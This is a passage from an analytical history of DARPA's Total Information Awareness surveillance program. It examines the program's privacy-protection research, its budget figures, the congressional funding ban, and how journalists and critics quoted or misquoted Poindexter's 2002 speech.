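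Dyer's second method was to filter out irrelevant or legally barred information before it entered the repository. His third was to have software agents mine the repository and delete anything unrelated to terrorism. Both methods require software that can recognize what is related to terrorism, an ability the office was still trying to develop. Deletion also conflicts with Senator's idea that plotters' actions look normal until someone combines them, because a record that seems useless at first might later complete a pattern. Dyer called the three methods initial steps that were "probably inadequate" and asked the audience for better ideas. Poindexter had not mentioned a trade-off between security and privacy in August, but Dyer later said at a conference on data privacy that "there has to be some trade-off", according to InformationWeek's *Total Information Awareness Project Undergoes First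 Test*.

### Selective revelation

Poindexter also said he had asked ISAT, a DARPA panel on information technology, to spend the summer studying how to have security and still keep privacy. He said he had begun discussions with the National Academy of Sciences about a longer study of information policy.

The ISAT panel's briefing, quoted in the National Research Council's *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program* (2008), proposed selective revelation, which places a security barrier between the analyst and the private data. The analyst sends a query through the barrier and gets back only a "high-level sanitized description" of the result. For example, an analyst might first learn that four people fit a pattern, then get permission to see their travel dates, and learn their names only after showing stronger grounds.

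Even answers with names removed can reveal information about individuals. Suppose an analyst asks how many passengers on a flight had bought a certain chemical, then asks the same about every passenger except the one in seat 4A. If the answers are five and four, the analyst knows that the passenger in 4A bought it. Preventing this is called inference control. Designers can add random error to the answers or limit the number of queries, but both make the system less useful to analysts.

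DARPA hired the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) to work on the problem. PARC's "privacy appliance" was to be a tamper-resistant device between the analyst and the database, controlled by an independent authority. It would check each user's permissions, block revealing combinations of queries, and keep a log that nobody could alter. PARC also planned to measure how much each analyst had learned from all sources together, and to withhold further information past a set threshold unless an authority approved more. DARPA acknowledged that this was hard because people can combine what they already know with other information in endless ways. The program's budget for fiscal 2003 was $3.9 million, about 3 percent of the total that DARPA's report listed for the office's programs.

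J. D. Tygar, a computer scientist who favored selective revelation, gave a practical reason for such research in a paper that neither endorsed nor criticized TIA. Companies such as Acxiom already combined personal data on a large scale, and he thought it unrealistic to expect governments not to do the same.

The National Research Council credited Poindexter in 2008 with "notable steps" to put privacy into the research, but it doubted that the methods would work. Its main objection was that protecting each database separately does not protect the combined data. For example, a clinic might release treatments by age and postal code, and an employer might release job titles by age and postal code. Neither file names anyone, but if only one 61-year-old lives in a certain postal code, the two files together link that person's job to their illness. This objection was central because TIA's purpose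 was to combine data in this way. PARC's designers had seen the problem, and one of their diagrams shows an appliance on each database and another on the combined data. The council found no detailed explanation of which protections each appliance should apply, or how to combine them with encryption methods that let databases compute a joint answer without exposing their contents.

The council also asked what analysts could do with data that a system had blurred for privacy. The proposals relied on k-anonymity, which the council described as reporting sums or averages for groups of k people. Averages may suit a health survey, but investigators are trying to find individuals. Once an authorized user receives exact, linked records, no confidentiality tool, including k-anonymity, limits the consequences.

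The council noted that few laws restricted government access to business records, so TIA could be lawful and still give investigators a far more intrusive picture of people's lives than they had before. DARPA had conceded in its report to Congress that scattered records give people a "practical obscurity" that TIA's search tools could eliminate.

### Ten million dollars or hundreds of millions

In November 2002 Aldridge, the under secretary of defense, told reporters that TIA would receive $10 million in fiscal 2003. EPIC put its total cost at $245 million. Belasco explained that Aldridge's figure covered only one year of work integrating the components into a prototype, while EPIC's covered three years and included the components.

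By Belasco's count, DARPA requested $110.6 million in fiscal 2003 for the nine efforts that its budget documents linked to TIA, including the $10 million. The request for everything the office managed was $137.5 million. Over fiscal 2001 to 2003, the linked efforts totaled $259.4 million and the whole office's efforts $317 million. She estimated that another $575 million might follow over the next four years.

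The $10 million was accurate as a budget line, but it badly understated the cost of the system Poindexter had described, which could not work without its components. The larger totals overstate it, because some of the research was years older than TIA and had other uses, such as translation. The $110.6 million also includes EARS, which was not on DARPA's list of linked programs, because the budget did not separate its funds from those of TIDES.

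### The ban and its exception

Congress cut off funding in section 8131 of the defense appropriations act for fiscal 2004. The section provides that "none of the funds" in that or any other act "may be obligated for the Terrorism Information Awareness Program". It defines the program to include its individual components and any successor at DARPA or elsewhere in the federal government.

The same section makes an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". It does not name these tools, but a classified annex describes them, and the foreign intelligence budget funded them. Agencies could deploy them only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". These limits apply to deployment and do not mention research.

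The public conference report on the act ordered Poindexter's office closed but let DARPA continue Bio-Surveillance, two wargaming programs, and the work on foreign speech and text.

Much of the research moved from DARPA to a group that worked mainly for the National Security Agency. Citing a 2006 National Journal article, the National Research Council reports that key projects got new names, apparently to conceal what they were, and kept their funding, often under the same contracts. The council's *Illustrative Government Data Mining Programs and Activity* (2008) lists TIA's status as "Withdrawn as such".

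The privacy research did not continue after the move. PARC stopped work on the appliance when DARPA's funding ended, and no prototype became public. Selective revelation was still claimed as a safeguard for MATRIX, a data-sharing project for state police forces, until its pilot ended in 2005, but no research program supported the claim.

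## How the speech was received and quoted

Around the time of the Anaheim conference, Poindexter's deputy Popp made the same case about transactions and signatures in nearly the same words at a meeting in Philadelphia. The first coverage was friendly. Government Executive's *Defense agency makes progress on homeland technologies* reported Popp's talk as news of technical progress. His examples of signatures included credit card purchases, applications for pilot's licenses, and science degrees that might point to expertise in weapons of mass destruction. The reporter did not mention privacy or quote a critic.

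The National Journal article that Government Executive carried in September did both, and it quoted Poindexter more fully than most later coverage did. The reporter included his promise to protect "the private information on innocent citizens" and his admission that mining real transactions raised significant policy issues. According to the article, Poindexter said his office would only build a prototype and would not put the technology to use. That is a fair inference from the script, but Poindexter had also made the "assured transition" of components part of TIA's primary goal. DARPA uses "transition" to mean getting a technology to the agencies that will use it.

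Bruce McConnell, a former White House technology specialist, told the reporter that his first reaction was that the office "sounds like a good idea". Harris Miller, head of an information technology trade association, backed the research as long as the office did not duplicate existing products and kept computer users' privacy in mind. Jerry Berman of the Center for Democracy & Technology was wary and saw unanswered questions about privacy and the public's right to know. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, found the aims so ambitious that he could not tell whether they were "visionary or delusional".

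Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's executive director, made the most specific criticism. After a recent talk with Poindexter, he thought him sincere but said that Poindexter heard "privacy" as "secret" and would guard personal information the way the government guards classified documents. Rotenberg said that privacy also concerns who uses information and for what. If officials used a central database to decide who could get a federal job or enter a federal building, people would need procedural rights even if the government kept its contents from outsiders. The speech is consistent with this criticism, since Poindexter promised to protect innocent people's information but did not mention any right to see a record, correct it or contest a decision based on it.

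### What the stovepipes separated

The public controversy began in November. *Pentagon Plans a Computer System That Would Peek at Personal Data* (Markoff, 2002), published in the New York Times on 9 November, reported that Poindexter wanted to "break down the stovepipes" that separate commercial and government databases. Only the quoted words are Poindexter's. In the script, he immediately explained that "we must share and collaborate between agencies". The stovepipes he described separate agencies from one another, and he did not mention companies in that passage.

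Markoff also drew on other Pentagon documents and speeches, and one of them may support his interpretation. Poindexter did want commercial records, since he called a few paragraphs later for mining the transaction space, and banks, airlines and telephone companies hold much of that data. So Markoff described a real aim but attached it to a phrase that meant something else in this speech. Readers of the article would not have learned that Poindexter also wanted agencies to share what they already had, which was much less contentious.

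Other parts of Markoff's account go beyond the speech. He wrote that analysts would get "instant access" to private records without a search warrant, and that Poindexter had argued for broad new powers to mine billions of details of electronic life. Poindexter did not discuss warrants or ask for legal powers in the speech, and he mentioned billions only when describing the artificial transactions for testing. Markoff had already used the phrase "instant access" in February, before the speech.

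Markoff quoted one whole sentence accurately, about finding new sources of data and mining information from them. He left out Poindexter's promises about privacy, but reported that DARPA's outside panel had just urged Tether to develop privacy technology alongside surveillance. Barbara Simons, a computer scientist, told him that colleagues worried about what a future administration might do with the system. Philip Zelikow, who directed a Markle Foundation task force on national security, thought DARPA understood the problem well.

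Other writers then took the quotations from Markoff. A commentary from the Cato Institute repeated Markoff's sentence about stovepipes but added "according to Poindexter", which attributed the reporter's gloss to Poindexter. The commentary also quotes Poindexter as saying that "we can achieve the necessary security we need and still have privacy". In the script, the word "how" comes before those words, which are part of a question he had set for the summer study. Omitting it makes him sound surer than he was but doesn't reverse his view, since he said elsewhere in the speech that technology could serve both security and privacy. The commentary's main argument relies on neither quotation but on the history of the First World War, when volunteers working with the Army carried out some six million investigations of civilians and the Army caught one German spy.

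Reason's *Poindexter's Laboratory* reused the sentence that Markoff had quoted in full, and joked that the government would be strip mining rather than mining. The sentence does show that Poindexter wanted new data, but the column also told readers that their information would go into one huge database, which he had not clearly said. The column credited his office with being "admirably up-front about its intentions".

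Safire's New York Times column of 14 November, *You Are a Suspect* (2002), drew the widest conclusions and referred to the speech least. It does not cite the speech, and credits Markoff and a Washington Post reporter with revealing the project. Safire wrote that Poindexter dismissed the wall between commercial snooping and government intrusion as bureaucratic "stovepiping". The script contains neither that word nor the dismissal. Within five days, a remark about agencies not sharing their files was being presented as contempt for a safeguard.

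Safire also quoted the Defense Department as planning "a virtual, centralized grand database", another phrase that Poindexter did not use in Anaheim. EPIC quotes nearly the same words next to a phrase about "ultra-large all-source information repositories", so they probably come from another DARPA document. Poindexter's list of transaction categories was broad enough to cover most of the records that Safire named, such as bank deposits, trips and prescriptions. Safire warned that all this would happen "in the next few weeks" unless Congress amended the homeland security bill, but Poindexter had described a prototype to be built up over several years. The speech described nothing like the "computer dossiers on 300 million Americans".

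Defenders of TIA traced its troubles to Safire's column. City Journal's *What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* dates the critics' triumph from 14 November, and Washington Examiner's *Total Misrepresentation* says earlier news reports had not caused "a ripple of concern". But Rotenberg and others had objected in September, so Safire enlarged an existing dispute. Stuart Taylor, in *Big Brother and Another Overblown Privacy Scare*, accused Safire of hyperventilating. He also thought the office had foolishly fed such fears with its emblem, an all-seeing eye on top of a pyramid, and its motto, "Knowledge Is Power".

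### Stanley on signal and noise

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union worked more closely from the text in an essay for the organization, which used DARPA's earlier statements to argue that the public's alarm was justified. He argued that if the government does not know who the terrorists are, it can detect them only by sorting through everyone's activities, so Poindexter's "noise" is personal information about millions of innocent people.

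Stanley was right that Poindexter had used the word "noise". In the speech, it referred to the ordinary transactions that his simulation would generate as a background, and he later told O'Harrow that innocent people's transactions were "noise in the system". The two men disagreed about the implications. Poindexter compared the search to walking into a room to check the model of the television. The visitor does not notice the threads in the carpet, although they are in plain view, and Poindexter argued that the software would pass over innocent people in the same way.

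In *Statement of Jay Stanley*, Stanley (2003) argued that people whom a computer scans and passes over have still been searched. He asked a Pentagon advisory committee to imagine computers that transcribe every telephone call in the country and alert the authorities only when a conversation matches a threat scenario. Nobody would hear the other calls, but people would still feel monitored and speak less freely. Poindexter's carpet-thread comparison does not answer this objection, because people, unlike threads, can know about the search and change what they do.

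The main excerpt in Stanley's essay is out of order. It starts with the line about detecting terrorists, continues with the lines about dots and repositories, and ends with the signature and the need to pick the signal out of the noise, which come before the dots in the script. The sentences are genuine and ellipses mark the gaps, but readers would assume that the passages are in their original order. The change puts "noise" last, just before Stanley explains it, though the original order supports his interpretation equally well. He also omitted Poindexter's remark that the system must track terrorists in order to protect people's rights, and his statement that the list of transaction categories was "meant to be inclusive", which would have helped Stanley's case.

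Stanley's claim that the search must cover everyone does not hold for a search that starts from intelligence reports, as Ted Senator's was meant to. Stanley quoted Senator's remark about tracking all the needle pieces all of the time, but left out that the search would start from those reports. Poindexter had set no such limit, so Stanley's inference is fairer to him than to Senator. Stanley also wrote that the goal was to "collect" information about everyone, but the National Research Council pointed out in 2008 that the records already existed, mostly in private databases, and that the privacy questions arose from the government's need for access to them.

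Poindexter wanted to "explore the multiple possibilities", by which he meant competing explanations of what terrorists may be planning. He wanted people with different points of view to build these explanations together, which is a way of checking hunches. Stanley took the phrase to mean that analysts would search through Americans' private lives by following their hunches, including prejudiced ones. This is his least faithful reading of the speech. But he had reason to worry about access, because Poindexter did want those people to have "access to all source data".

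Stanley also quoted Poindexter's goal of treating the world's scattered databases "as if they were one centralized data base". He left out the second half of the sentence, which gave Genisys another goal, to develop privacy protection. Readers therefore could not see that Poindexter had given both jobs to the same program, although Stanley had quoted the promise of privacy at length earlier in the essay and dismissed it as bland reassurance.

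Stanley understood the words "as if" correctly. He argued that the databases could stay where they were and still have all the potential for abuse of a single one. He used the line again in June 2003, after DARPA had told Congress that it was not creating a centralized database, and compared the system to an Internet search engine, whose users neither know nor care where the pages are stored. His argument is good on what an analyst could see but weaker on control, because a company that keeps its own database could in principle log the government's queries or refuse them.

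### A signature of warfare or of people

EPIC's *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)*, a web page last updated in 2005, describes TIA as an attempt to capture the "information signature" of people so that the government could track terrorists and criminals engaged in "low-intensity/low-density" warfare and crime. InternetNews' *Web Sites Target Poindexter's Privacy*, a report on activists targeting Poindexter's own privacy, uses the same phrase about people's signatures. In the script of Poindexter's speech, a form of warfare, rather than people, "has an information signature".

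EPIC had some basis for the change. Poindexter had also said that people in terrorist organizations would leave signatures, and Popp had told his Philadelphia audience that a person's walk creates one. But a signature of people in general suggests a profile of each individual, while Poindexter was describing the traces of a plot.

The addition of crime has less support. Poindexter counted law enforcement among the system's users, but terrorism was the only target he named, apart from a vague phrase about tracking "those that mean us harm". Stanley had predicted that the government would extend TIA from terrorists to murderers to thieves, but EPIC presented this wider use as the program's purpose.

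### The Pentagon's answers

Aldridge, the under secretary of defense, defended TIA six days after Safire's column. He called it an "experimental prototype" and said of its test data that "there are no privacy issues" (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2002). The significant policy issues Poindexter had spoken of concerned the mining of real transactions. He too had said that synthetic data would let the research proceed without intruding on anyone.

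Aldridge was less consistent about what data the experiment used. He first said that it would use no detailed real information, then that it used some real data that were legally available, and then that he did not know what kind. He also said that nothing in the study dealt with individuals. Poindexter later told O'Harrow that the program had run experiments with real data on real people, all of it foreign.

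While trying to calm critics, Aldridge described a broader program than Poindexter had in his speech, which referred to "foreign terrorist activities". When a reporter suggested that the effort was directed more at foreign nationals, Aldridge said no. Another reporter brought up Timothy McVeigh, the American who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and Aldridge replied with the examples of buying chemicals or a gun. Asked whether every telephone call would enter the database, he answered, "Hypothetically, yes."

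Aldridge also said that police would go through the same legal proceedings as they already did. Stanley objected that no such proceedings existed for many records held by companies, and that the FBI already had a contract with ChoicePoint, which sold personal data. Poindexter had been more candid in August, when he said that the United States and other countries had "just begun to consider" the issues.

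Reporters also pressed Aldridge on why he had chosen Poindexter, who had once been convicted of lying to Congress. Aldridge cited Poindexter's passion for the project and said that other agencies would operate the finished tool. Tether (2002) wrote in an email that only Poindexter had the "vision, passion and intellect" for the job.

Popp gave a more technical defense in Government Executive's *Total Information Awareness official responds to criticism*, which appeared while Senator Ron Wyden was trying to suspend the program's funding. He called false positives a "red herring", arguing that the experts' attack templates would narrow the search to perhaps a few dozen databases. He also denied that TIA would rely on data mining to look for anomalies. That is consistent with the August talks, in which Ted Senator rejected a search for outliers. The figure of a few dozen databases is harder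 to reconcile with Poindexter's inclusive list and his reference to databases worldwide. Even a few dozen databases could cover a great many people, since a single airline's reservation system holds records on millions.

Chris Westphal, whose company made data-mining software, said that templates fail because human behavior is hard to measure. His company had written behavioral templates to help the US Customs Service catch drug smugglers at the Mexican border, and they produced "a ton of false positives". Westphal had a grievance because he had trademarked the phrase "total information awareness" before DARPA used it, but he also had practical experience with templates.

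In May 2003 Tether told Congress that DARPA did not plan to use transaction data held by private companies, and added, "I don't think we've ever said that". Stanley contrasted this with Poindexter's statement that the transaction space "needs to be mined". Tether's remark is literally true of the speech, because Poindexter did not name private companies. But the government would probably have had to get most of the records of credit card purchases and travel bookings that his office had in mind from those companies.

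### Poindexter's letter of resignation

Poindexter resigned in August 2003, after a separate uproar over his office's plan for an online futures market on events in the Middle East. According to OODA Loop (2003), he still argued in his letter for finding terrorists' plans in credit card purchases, travel reservations and e-mail. He wanted to overcome the barriers among intelligence agencies and also to gain access to information the government did not have. Markoff had combined these two aims in his sentence about stovepipes. The letter states them separately and confirms both, which also makes Tether's denial in May look misleading.

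Nextgov's *Poindexter leaving DARPA* (2003) quotes Poindexter as writing that a great deal of misunderstanding remained "although we have tried to be very open about our work". In another passage, quoted by CBS News, he regretted having failed to reassure the public "that we do not intend to spy on them". His complaint had some merit on the details, since the speech contains neither the dossiers nor the timetable that Safire described. But the critics had understood his central proposal, which was to search the records of ordinary life for terrorists. His claim of openness is only partly right. DARPA had published the speech, but he had turned down interviews, and EPIC had to sue for his office's letters.

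Government Executive's *Lightning Rod* (2004), a sympathetic profile, agreed with Poindexter that many reporters and columnists had got their facts wrong. Brian Sharkey, who had worked with him on Genoa, suggested that he also had trouble because he explained his ideas "at a very abstract level". The script supports this, since Poindexter gave no example of a transaction in it and left that to a slide. That made it easy for Stanley to call "transaction space" a fancy name for the records of everything everyone is doing.

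Poindexter changed his emphasis as the Senate prepared to cancel the program's funds. *Finding the Face of Terror in Data* (Poindexter, 2003), his New York Times article of 10 September, began with the data that the government already had but could not analyze fast enough. He wrote that the goal was to help the government "connect the dots", a phrase he had belittled in the Anaheim speech as the talk of "certain agencies and apologists".

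### Reviewers after the cancellation

The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee (TAPAC), which the Pentagon set up in February 2003 during the controversy, delivered its final report in 2004. According to American City & County's *Panel Urges New Protection On Federal "Data Mining"*, the committee wanted the government to search digital data for terrorists, but with privacy safeguards set by law. Government Executive's profile cites the committee's finding that the research had "worthwhile ends" as a sign that opinion was turning in Poindexter's favor, but the committee's full description of TIA was "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends".

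The longest quotation is in the National Research Council's 2008 study, which reproduces the whole paragraph on the transaction space. It includes the closing sentence, which Stanley's essay omits, where Poindexter said that transaction data would "supplement our more conventional intelligence collection". The council introduced the paragraph as an example of two research questions: how data mining might help investigators and how technology might reduce the harm to privacy. The paragraph covers only the first, because Poindexter discussed privacy elsewhere in the speech.

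The council also quoted K. A. Taipale, a scholar of law and technology, who thought that the critics' victory in getting TIA's funds cut was likely to be "pyrrhic". He argued that a focused, public research project allowed Congress to oversee the work and the public to debate it, and could have built privacy protection into the tools. Without it, he said, similar projects would continue in agencies that outsiders could not easily review. The council largely agreed, and thought Congress had driven the Pentagon's data mining out of public view and blocked the privacy research.

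What happened to the research supports Taipale on both points, but he assumed that an open program would have stayed open once its tools worked and agencies began to use them on real cases. Stanley, by contrast, expected its operators to lobby for more data. Congress also chose the secrecy itself when it exempted classified work from the ban. Even with the critics' campaign, it could still have stopped that work too or funded the privacy research separately.
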